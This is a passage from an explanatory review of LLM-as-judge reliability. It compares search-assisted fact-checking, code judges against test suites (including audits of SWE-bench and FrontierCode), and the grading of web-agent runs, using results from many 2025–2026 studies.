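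Without search, the judges accepted far too many answers, as one would expect if their knowledge was as outdated as that of the models they judged. Search brought their acceptance rates close to GPT-4's. It raised their accuracy by an average of 16 points on FreshQA but only about one point on TriviaQA, whose questions they could mostly grade from memory.

The FreshQA labels are imperfect, however, because the references date from 18 December 2024 and SAGE searched the live web in 2025. One question is where EMNLP, a conference on language processing, takes place "this year". SAGE found Suzhou, the 2025 location, whereas the reference presumably gives Miami, the 2024 location. If a model answered "Miami", SAGE would be right to reject it, but the rejection would count as an error. The accuracy figures may therefore understate how well SAGE did.

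People labelled the answers to two other question sets, AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) and HotpotQA, neither of which focuses on recent changes. The next table shows GPT-4o-mini's agreement (κ) with those labels when it judged its own answers.

| Method | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| No search, majority of ten verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| One search, results passed straight to the judge | 0.65 | 0.58 |
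| SAGE, one round | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| SAGE, three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search helped more than taking ten verdicts, presumably because repetition can't supply a fact the model lacks. With three rounds, switching the search engine to Tavily lowered κ on AmbigQA from 0.91 to 0.70, so a κ measured with one search engine doesn't apply to another.

Badshah and colleagues also examined 100 answers from these two sets on which SAGE and the human majority disagreed. In 32% of cases the judge had accurate evidence but reasoned badly from it. In 23% it misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing. Other causes were too little evidence (15%), invented support (13%) and conflicting results (7%). These shares add up to only 90%. The sample includes no FreshQA questions, so it can't show how often old pages misled the judge.

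The invented support came from cases in which the search results were inconclusive and the judge relied on its memory. SAGE's prompt instructs the judge to use its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive. This is a poor rule for recent events, because web coverage is often thin when the judge's memory is also out of date.

### More verdicts, and more wrong ones

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, measured the downside of search more directly. They had GPT-4o write 47 news reports from prompts with deliberate errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They divided the reports by hand into 697 claims, of which 532 were false. GPT-4o checked each claim from memory, and again with up to five search results.

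| Outcome | All claims: memory | All claims: search | True claims: memory | True claims: search | False claims: memory | False claims: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 49% | 69% | 87% | 67% | 38% | 70% |
| Wrong verdict | 4.7% | 13% | 2.4% | 15% | 5.5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 45% | 16% | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

(The small remainder are right verdicts with wrong reasons.)

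Search let GPT-4o judge many more claims, but a smaller share of its verdicts were right (84%, compared with 91% from memory). Both figures include right verdicts with wrong reasons.

Search also made GPT-4o worse at recognising true claims, so the overall improvement depends on the unusual mix of claims, three-quarters of which were false. If the rates in the table held for other mixes, search would lower the share of correct verdicts whenever more than about 62% of the claims were true. The claims a judge checks would often be above that threshold when the system being graded is fairly accurate.

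Irrelevant search results caused 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts, faulty reasoning caused 27, and the other ten followed searches that returned nothing. Searches returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Most of those verdicts were right, but Yao and colleagues suspect that the model treated the lack of results as a sign that the claim was false, which was usually correct in this dataset. A lack of news coverage suggests that a claimed volcanic eruption in Massachusetts was invented, but a real free concert in a small town might also get no coverage.

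In another test, a judge with web search was less reliable when it accepted answers than when it rejected them. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) asked GPT-4o questions about Singapore government policy after removing the relevant fact from its documents, so when it answered, it was often wrong. GPT-4.1 compared the answers with the expected ones and sorted them into fully correct, partly correct and mostly wrong. A version of Gemini with web search then judged the same answers without seeing the expected ones.

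Gemini judged 59% of the mostly wrong answers factual and 21% non-factual, and was uncertain about the rest. Two-thirds of the answers it judged factual were mostly wrong. Its non-factual verdicts were right 98.7% of the time. That figure is easier to reach because about three-quarters of all the answers were mostly wrong, but Gemini also judged fewer than 1% of the fully or partly correct answers non-factual.

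Foo and colleagues conclude that Gemini is better at confirming facts than at finding errors. But someone using its verdicts can rely only on its rejections. Some of the mostly wrong answers may also have been true statements that missed the expected point, which a judge would have trouble noticing without the expected answer.

A better prompt can sometimes improve a judge's accuracy almost as much as search does. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges a tool that divides a long answer into separate facts and searches the web for each. They tested it on pairs of long factual answers in which one answer had planted errors. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a detailed prompt that had it write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached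 78% without search, and adding the tool raised that to only 80%.

That prompt probably wouldn't replace search for recent events, because writing an answer first helps only if the judge knows the facts. Findeis and colleagues also tried tools that run code or check arithmetic. These helped on hard programming problems, lowered accuracy by up to nine points on simple ones, and gave mixed results in maths. So a developer should compare a search tool with a better prompt before paying for the extra calls.

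### A record with missing entries

Some fields record which document replaced which, so a judge in those fields need not rely on web search. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests what happens when such a record is incomplete. It uses internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents called RFCs. The publisher's index shows which RFC replaced which and when, so the researchers could get the correct verdicts from it without human labelling.

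They chose 48 replacements. Each item asks which document specifies a particular technology on a given date, and supplies an answer that cites one RFC. Every replacement comes with four matched items:

| Item | The answer cites | Right verdict | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC, after its replacement | Reject | Tests whether the judge notices the replacement |
| Control | The new RFC, on the same date | Accept | Catches a judge that rejects current documents |
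| Date control | The old RFC, before the new one existed | Accept | Catches a judge that rejects anything old |
| Decoy | A different old RFC, which a newer one updated but didn't replace | Accept | Catches a judge that rejects anything with a newer neighbour |

In a pilot study, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as the leading models, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls. It was rejecting old documents regardless of the date in the question, which the fault count alone would not have shown.

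In the main study, the judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents in each pair, without any sentence stating the replacement. In most conditions, the prompt also included a line from the record showing whether the cited RFC was still in force. The researchers then randomly removed half of the replacements from the record, so the line wrongly read "in force" for the 24 faults affected.

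A fault counted as caught only if the judge named the cited RFC and objected to it because it had been replaced. Judges often object for other reasons. Given only the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 controls, but never on the grounds that the document was out of date. Counting every objection would have made it look as though Gemini often mistook current documents for outdated ones.

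With the complete record, all four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looks up each RFC in the record would catch all 48, so this result doesn't show that the judges read the documents. The next table covers the 24 faults whose entries the researchers had removed, none of which the program would catch.

| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning |
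|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" line, the judge accepted the answer without objection. Rewording the line to "no replacement recorded" hardly helped, even though that statement was true. In one case, Gemini accepted an answer that cited RFC 1142 even though the newer document's title was "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic".

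A judge could have detected the conflict but been unable to report it, because the form offered no suitable reason. When the researchers added one, Gemini selected it for 14 of the 24 faults, GPT-5.5 for two, Gemma for three and Claude for none. With that option, Gemini could therefore often identify conflicts it had previously left unreported. The other three still rarely reported any.

### What the warning restored

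The warning told the judges that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. With it, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught about as many faults as they had from the texts alone, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered only five of the 13 catches it had lost. (In the anchoring experiments described earlier, an instruction to ignore an old score worked less well.)

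False alarms on the decoys also returned with the warning. Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 had wrongly flagged eight of the 48 decoys and Gemini six. Neither flagged any with the "in force" line, but with the warning they flagged eight and six again. The researchers take this as a sign that the judges switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two. They argue that a judge that weighed both would have had no reason to flag more decoys, since the record was right about all of them.

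But a judge can't tell which "in force" lines are right, so a warning should make it trust all of them less. A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose a record lists no false replacements but misses a share m of the real ones. If a document has no entry, then:

odds of replacement after checking the record = odds before × m

In a complete record, m is zero, so a missing entry proves that the document is still in force, but in this experiment m was one half. A judge that was 90% sure from the texts that an RFC was out of date (odds of 9 to 1) should still have been about 82% sure after finding no entry (odds of 4.5 to 1). It should therefore have kept most of its correct detections and most of its false alarms. The return of the false alarms doesn't show whether the judges weighed the evidence, especially since the warning didn't tell them how much of the record was missing.

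The study has too few items to rank the judges. The researchers repeated the test with a second random half of the record removed, and every judge again made fewer catches. Gemini fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0. However, the two halves shared 12 replacements, so together they cover only 36. In the pilot, which removed different entries, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it made from the texts.

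Internet standards may also be unusually easy to judge from their texts. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new RFCs had nearly identical titles, and the judges caught between 29 and 33 of those faults without a record. Among the 15 pairs with different titles, GPT-5.5 caught 13 but Claude caught only seven and Gemma two. Every decoy that the judges wrongly flagged from the texts alone also had a near-identical title, which suggests that they treat resemblance as a sign of replacement. An amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original, so judges might miss more replacements there. (Some of the flagged decoys were also debatable. One newer RFC introduced a new version of a protocol, which a reader might prefer to cite.)

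Real records also don't lose entries at random. They probably lack recent changes most often, which are the ones a judge is least likely to know about. A developer can repeat the experiment on another collection by removing known entries from its record and comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the damaged record. If the judge catches no more of the affected faults than a lookup program does, completing the record will help more than changing the judge.

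### Pages that models find but do not use

Two studies from October 2026 examine how search goes wrong for models that answer questions or check claims. They are only indirect evidence about judges, which grade another model's output, but a judge with search has to go through much the same steps.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026. In one test, dated 8 August, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of the pages. It said he was, citing an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March.

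Checking a claim like this is close to judging. Half the claims in this test gave the current fact and half the outdated one, so guessing would be right about half the time. Without search, the models were right 46% to 58% of the time when they gave an answer. They reached 77% to 94% when given a fixed set of search results, and Luna reached 97.5% with its own search tool. The results without search support the previous section's argument that a model can't verify a fact that changed after its training.

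In 54% of the cases where Luna used its own search tool, it relied on the short extracts in the results without opening a page. Across all the models in the fixed-results test, 6.4% of answers based only on extracts were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. Part of that gap may reflect differences between models, since Qwen3 8B relied most on extracts and was also the least accurate.

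A more controlled test used 50 claims that each named an athlete's former club. When the models had to find the right page among ten search results, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of the 50 outdated claims and GPT-OSS 20B accepted 11 of 47. When the researchers put the right page in the prompt, Gemma accepted none and GPT-OSS accepted one. Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. It had accepted only one of the 50 claims without any evidence, so search made it more likely to accept an outdated claim. If a developer knows which page settles a question, giving the judge that page is safer than having it search.

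A model may still answer wrongly after finding the right page. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 144 questions about changing facts. The best, GPT-5.4, got 70% right with search. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, it was mainly because conflicting material misled them even when they had the evidence they needed.

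Hu and colleagues then varied the other documents in the prompt but kept the correct ones. One question is about the record for Album of the Year wins, which sound engineers hold. An old page may name a former record holder, and a new page that covers only performing artists may name Taylor Swift. The researchers also put new dates on some old pages, inserted false facts into copies of the correct documents, and gave both kinds suspicious web addresses.

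| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right documents only | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| With redated and false pages as well, web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same pages, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone did little harm, probably because choosing the newest document was usually enough to get the right answer. Models also relied heavily on labels such as web addresses and dates. Swapping the addresses of the right and wrong documents, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, and swapping the dates lowered it by 7.3. Asking the model to assess each document before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when addresses were visible. The same step lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%, so a developer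 would have to test it on the specific judge being used.

### What the evidence must contain

Judging a time-sensitive claim requires knowing where the evidence comes from, when the fact applied and whether the evidence would show a later change. In the PayPal example, the source was the company's own website, which is normally a good authority on who runs the company. But the page was too old, and Luna did not search further for a newer one.

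A publication date isn't enough to prevent this. If PayPal had republished the old article in August, the article would have had a recent date but named the wrong chief executive. The evidence should therefore state when Lores took the job as well as when the page appeared, as a dated reference would.

The judge also needs to know how complete the evidence is. Large American companies report changes of senior officers in filings to the securities regulator, and Walters and colleagues used those filings as a source of correct answers. If a judge sees every such filing up to the date of the question and none reports a later change, that is strong evidence that Lores still holds the post. Finding no later change in ten search results is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one.

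The judge should have an option for claims that the evidence can't settle. Walters and colleagues allowed "cannot verify" in most of their tests, whereas SAGE requires true or false. For a question asked on 8 August 2026, a useful line of evidence would be "Enrique Lores, chief executive since 1 March 2026, according to company filings; all filings checked to 8 August 2026, no later change found."

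## Code: reading a program compared with running it

A program is easier to check than a claim about who runs PayPal, because anyone can run it and see what it does. A judge that only reads the code has to predict what the program would do. Researchers therefore compare code judges' verdicts with test results, although the tests can also be wrong.

### How a test suite grades a program

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. A program passes a test suite only if it passes every test in it. Suppose the task is to round a price to whole euros, with 50 cents rounding up. One programmer writes:

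```python
def round_price(price):
    return round(price)
```

This is wrong, because Python's built-in `round` takes a half to the nearest even number, so €2.50 becomes €2. Another programmer writes a correct version:

```python
import math

def round_price(price):
    return math.floor(price + 0.5)
```

| Price | Required | Wrong version | Right version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
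| 3.50 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.50 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The wrong version passes a suite with only the first three prices, even though one of them ends in 50 cents. A judge that treats `round` as following the rule taught in school also accepts it. Now suppose the test author had put the rounding in a helper function called `half_up`, and the tests import it by name. The right version has no `half_up`, so it fails before the tests check any prices.

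Test suites make two kinds of error. They can accept wrong programs when no test covers the inputs on which those programs fail, which lowers specificity, and they can reject correct programs when a test checks for something the task doesn't require, which lowers sensitivity.

Running a program shows exactly what it did with particular inputs on a particular machine, but not how it would handle other inputs or whether the next programmer will understand the code. A judge that reads the source can consider untested inputs and see how the code is organised, but it can only predict how the program will behave.

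Grading a change to existing software takes two groups of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one group that fails before the change and should pass after it, which shows that the change solves the problem. The other group passes before the change and should still pass afterward, which shows that nothing else broke. Without the first group, a patch that changes nothing can pass. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) manually compares model-written versions of 212 code changes with the human originals, and finds that passing a project's test suite didn't guarantee correct code and that some of the faulty patches were empty.

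### How well judges predict test results

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, built 5,352 pairs from programming-competition problems, each with one answer that passed the tests and one that failed. The judges had three tasks:

- **Programs:** choose the correct one of two programs.
- **Repairs:** choose the correct one of two repairs to a faulty program, given its error message.
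- **Test cases:** choose which of two test cases states the right output for its input.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders and couldn't declare a tie, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows five of the 26 judges.

| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 66% | 53% |
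| Self-Taught 70B | 57% | 60% | 52% |

The first three judges reason at length before giving a verdict. Qwen3 8B beat Self-Taught, a model almost nine times its size that Meta had trained specifically for judging. Most judges did worst on test cases, probably because these include no code to follow, so the judge has to solve the problem itself to know the right output.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90% of the program pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on only 70% of those it had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also less accurate on JudgeBench when it judged its own responses. A model that overlooks a case when writing a program may well overlook it again when judging the program.

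Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better when the correct answer came second. Qwen3 32B did better with the correct answer first when judging programs but second when judging repairs, so no single correction for position would work for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of code judges, reports that earlier research found similar sensitivity to the model, the task format and the prompt.

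Jiang and colleagues also had judges score each program separately from 1 to 5. About half the pairs received equal scores. QwQ 32B, for example, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, scored it lower in 7%, and tied the rest. Settling those ties by coin toss would raise its accuracy to 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. Most of the gap between 46% and 77% therefore comes from ties. A five-point scale is also an odd choice for judging correctness, since a program is either correct or incorrect.

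These judges date from 2025 or earlier. The study also treats the test results as correct, so a judge that finds a real bug in a program that passed the tests loses a point for it.

### Rejections that exposed faulty tests

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs in matched pairs, one correct and one with a bug, and asked whether each program met its requirement. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

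In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the original programs and scoring, the new models rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs under the longer prompt, compared with an average of 60.7% in Jin and Chen's results.

Farrag then checked the labels. One of the three sets, MBPP, came with tests that the original code defined but never ran. Its 533 pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so one wrong label could count against a judge several times. Farrag removed programs when stronger tests contradicted their labels, then searched for inputs that would break the supposedly correct programs that the judges had rejected. The search found defects in 79 programs that had passed the first check.

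With the labels corrected, the error rates were much lower:

| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Buggy programs accepted | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Much of the judges' apparent excess strictness therefore came from errors in the benchmark. The corrected figures may somewhat overstate the judges' accuracy, because Farrag looked for hidden defects only in programs the judges had rejected. If a judge accepted a program with a defect that the tests missed, the program kept its "correct" label. The programs are also short, and they come from well-known public benchmarks, so many of them may have been in the judges' training data.

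Judges wrongly reject correct code more often when the code is harder. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. A developer choosing a code judge should therefore pay particular attention to how much correct code it rejects.

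The error rates don't measure how useful the explanations are. When Claude Haiku rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it traced the call for 35 and 21 and showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same pair. It also supplied a working fix. A failing test would have shown only that the function never returned an answer. Across correct rejections under the longer prompt, 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the tests; the figure was 85.1% where Farrag had the strongest test suites.

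### Thin tests and badly written ones

The weakness of small test suites has been well known since 2023, when Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus. They generated about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a popular set of 164 small programming tasks. The new tests caught many wrong programs that the original ones had accepted and lowered models' measured pass rates by up to 29%.

More tests don't help if the expected outputs are wrong. EvalPlus gets these outputs by running a reference program, so any bug in the reference carries over into them. Farrag found one such case in MBPP+, the extended version of MBPP, where the reference had the same defect as the program under test.

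Models that judge code well can still write poor tests. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models judged whether programs were correct with an F1 score of 0.74 to 0.90 (F1 combines the share of correct programs a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right). The test suites that the same models wrote for the same tasks caught 94% to 99.8% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

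A test suite can reject most correct programs even when most of its tests are right, because one wrong expected output can fail them all. If each of ten tests has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole suite has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of being right. A developer who only counts the bugs a generated suite catches won't notice that it also rejects correct programs.

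### Tests borrowed from real projects

SWE-bench takes its tests from open-source projects rather than inventing them. Each problem consists of a reported issue and the code before the fix, and the tests, which the model doesn't see, come from the actual fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

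In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of those problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** required a particular implementation. In one problem from the project pylint, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. This is the `half_up` error in a real benchmark.
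- **Wide tests (18.8%)** checked for behaviour that the description left out. One fix to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
- **Other flaws** accounted for the remaining 5.1%.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was already 80.9%.

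Some models had memorised information about the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning stated that the parameter had been introduced around version 4.1 of the software. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

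The two faults make each other worse. A narrow test rejects a good solution from a model that works the problem out, but accepts a solution from a model that has memorised the expected names. These errors don't average out over many problems, because they consistently favour models that have seen the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, with a final check by a researcher, classed 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, while a panel of engineers classed 34.1% as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

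Models had nonetheless reached a pass rate of 80.3% on Pro. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must be passing at least a third of those. Some broken tasks have the opposite fault: their tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A model's score on Pro could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which faults affect it more.

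### What maintainers reject

Even a sound test suite checks only part of what a project considers when deciding whether to accept a change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it adds it to the project.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

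The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. This adjustment narrowed the average gap between the models' test scores and their acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

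The maintainers gave two kinds of reasons. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests didn't check enough. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Tests that only check behaviour aren't meant to catch these problems, so accepting such a patch is an error only if someone reads the score as the share of usable patches.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue on which a valid patch had failed the tests. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because a patch can work and still not be good enough to merge, and because 27 issues are too few to give a precise rate.

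The comparison disadvantages the models because they had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. It also favors them because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require. The human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, and larger changes would give maintainers more to object to. Newer models may do better, but we can't tell from their test scores alone.

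### Grading whether a change is fit to merge

FrontierCode tries to build the maintainers' standards into the grading. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which the software company Cognition released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and set out what a change would need in order to be merged. The grading combines six methods:

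| Method | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | Whether the change solves the problem |
| Adapted tests | The same, after a language model adjusts the tests or code to fit the names and wording that the solution uses |
| Commands | Whether the project builds and passes its existing checks |
| Reversed tests | Whether the tests that the model wrote fail on the original, faulty code |
| Scope checks | Whether the change stays within limits on files and size, sometimes with a language model checking where in a file it falls |
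| Model review | Whether the code meets a written criterion, such as being easy to read |

The maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The language model judges only the parts that fixed tests can't check, rather than giving an overall verdict, and the maintainers decide in advance how much each part counts.

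The adapted tests address the `get_annotation` problem. If a correct solution uses a different function name, the tool changes the name in the tests before running them. This creates a new risk that a model will change the tests too much and make them fit a wrong solution.

One task asked for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a project to the standard error stream. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same as the preferred solution's, so testing it could not reveal the difference. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there, and FrontierCode treats this flaw as a blocker.

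A test that accepts only one of two equivalent programs is over-specific if the grade is meant to show whether the program works, but it can be valid if the grade is meant to show whether the maintainer would merge it. The same is true of tests for requirements that the task doesn't state. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more weight on "thoroughness", for example by checking that a model told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in a similar place. That resembles the SymPy tests, which covered two extra issues. The difference is whether a competent programmer could infer the extra requirement from the code, which someone has to judge for every task.

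Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria than its predecessor, draws on 55% more projects and requires larger changes. Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
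| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models far more clearly, but a benchmark could do that by grading strictly on things that don't matter. Its scores are also not shares of mergeable changes, because a change that passes all the blockers can still lose points for style. The best evidence of validity would be a study like METR's, in which maintainers review changes that FrontierCode has already graded, without seeing the grades. The June announcement instead describes how authors tried to cheat their own grading and wrote alternative solutions to see whether it would reject them. It also reports an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but applies that figure in one place to wrong solutions accepted and in another to all grading errors, so it's unclear what the figure measures.

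### Using both signals

Tests and judges tend to make different mistakes, so combining them should help. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), Jain, Singh and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified. Their coding agent wrote several patches for each problem, and a verifier chose which one to submit. One verifier wrote and ran its own tests, while another read the patch and the agent's record of its work. The agent solved about 42–43% of the problems with either verifier alone and 51% with both. The tests often couldn't distinguish between patches, while style influenced the other verifier's choices. A problem counted as solved if the patch passed the benchmark's own tests, so some of the gain may reflect the flaws that OpenAI later found in the benchmark.

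Giving a judge the test results doesn't always help. Farrag describes two 2026 studies with different outcomes. In Guo and colleagues' study, five of six models rejected fewer acceptable patches when they saw the official test results instead of unchecked evidence, and two of them then judged every patch correctly. The official results came close to giving the judges the answer, so this study shows the most that such evidence could achieve. In Zhan and colleagues' study, telling two judges that all the tests had passed made no significant difference.

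Jin and Chen instead use execution to check the judge. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra generated inputs, and can overturn the rejection. Farrag found that the filter, when given the benchmark's hidden tests, overturned 62 of 195 false rejections. But these programs were labeled correct because they had passed tests, so accepting every program that passed would have overturned nearly all the false rejections. The filter makes more sense when a developer has only a few example tests and doesn't trust them to show whether a program is correct.

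Judges are perhaps most useful for deciding what a test failure means. A test written for an old version of a program may fail on the new one because of a bug, or because the programmer meant to change the behaviour. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that gives several judges the test, the error it produced, the code change and the change's apparent purpose. The judges rate whether the new behaviour is unexpected, and the system passes their ratings and reasons to a person. Running the test has already shown what the program did, so the judges only have to decide whether that behaviour was intended.

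### Cost, coverage and repeatability

A good test suite takes a long time to write but little time to run. The 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode took more than 40 hours each, or over 6,000 hours in total. That effort makes sense for a benchmark that will be used to grade many models, but not for a script that someone will use once. A judge doesn't need tests or a working copy of the software, so it can review code that nobody has prepared for testing. The cost per verdict stays roughly the same however many verdicts the judge gives.

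Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, while a judge can look for cases the tests omit. The 79 defective programs that Farrag found are good evidence of this, because the judges' rejections prompted the search. A sensible use of a cheap judge is therefore to review programs that have already passed the tests and to turn each objection into a new test. If the objection is that `round_price` fails on €2.50, running it on that input quickly settles the question.

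Test results are more repeatable than judges' verdicts, but not perfectly so. OpenAI found that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Jin and Chen's released code counted process startup time toward the time limit, so many correct programs failed their own tests on Farrag's busy computer. A developer can find and remove the causes of these failures, unlike those of a judge's inconsistent verdicts.

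Tests can't check whether code is readable, and human judgment is an uncertain standard too. Raters in the study by He and colleagues often disagreed about how readable code was, and METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Scope is easier to grade because a program can count the files and lines that a change touches, so a judge only has to decide whether the task required changing them.

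## Agents: checking the end state compared with reading the record of actions

An agent that books a flight or edits a spreadsheet usually leaves a changed account or file rather than a program to run. It also leaves a record of its clicks, its typing, the screens it saw and often its written reasoning. A program can check the end state, for example by looking for the booking in the airline's database. Alternatively, an LLM judge can read the record and decide whether the agent did what the user asked.

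### One purchase and two ways to misgrade it

One task in a simulated web shop was to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right one, Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart and stopped. A GPT-4o judge read the record of its actions and concluded that the agent had bought the cereal. A program that checked the shop's database for an order would have found none.

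Suppose another agent places the order but also buys a toaster. A program that only checks for an order of Cocoa Puffs would pass this run. A stricter program could require the shop's orders to match a stored list exactly, which would catch the toaster. But if another box with a character cost the same as the Cocoa Puffs, the stricter program would also fail an agent that bought that box instead. A judge reading the record might detect both the extra purchase and the equal prices.

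### Expert labels on 1,302 runs

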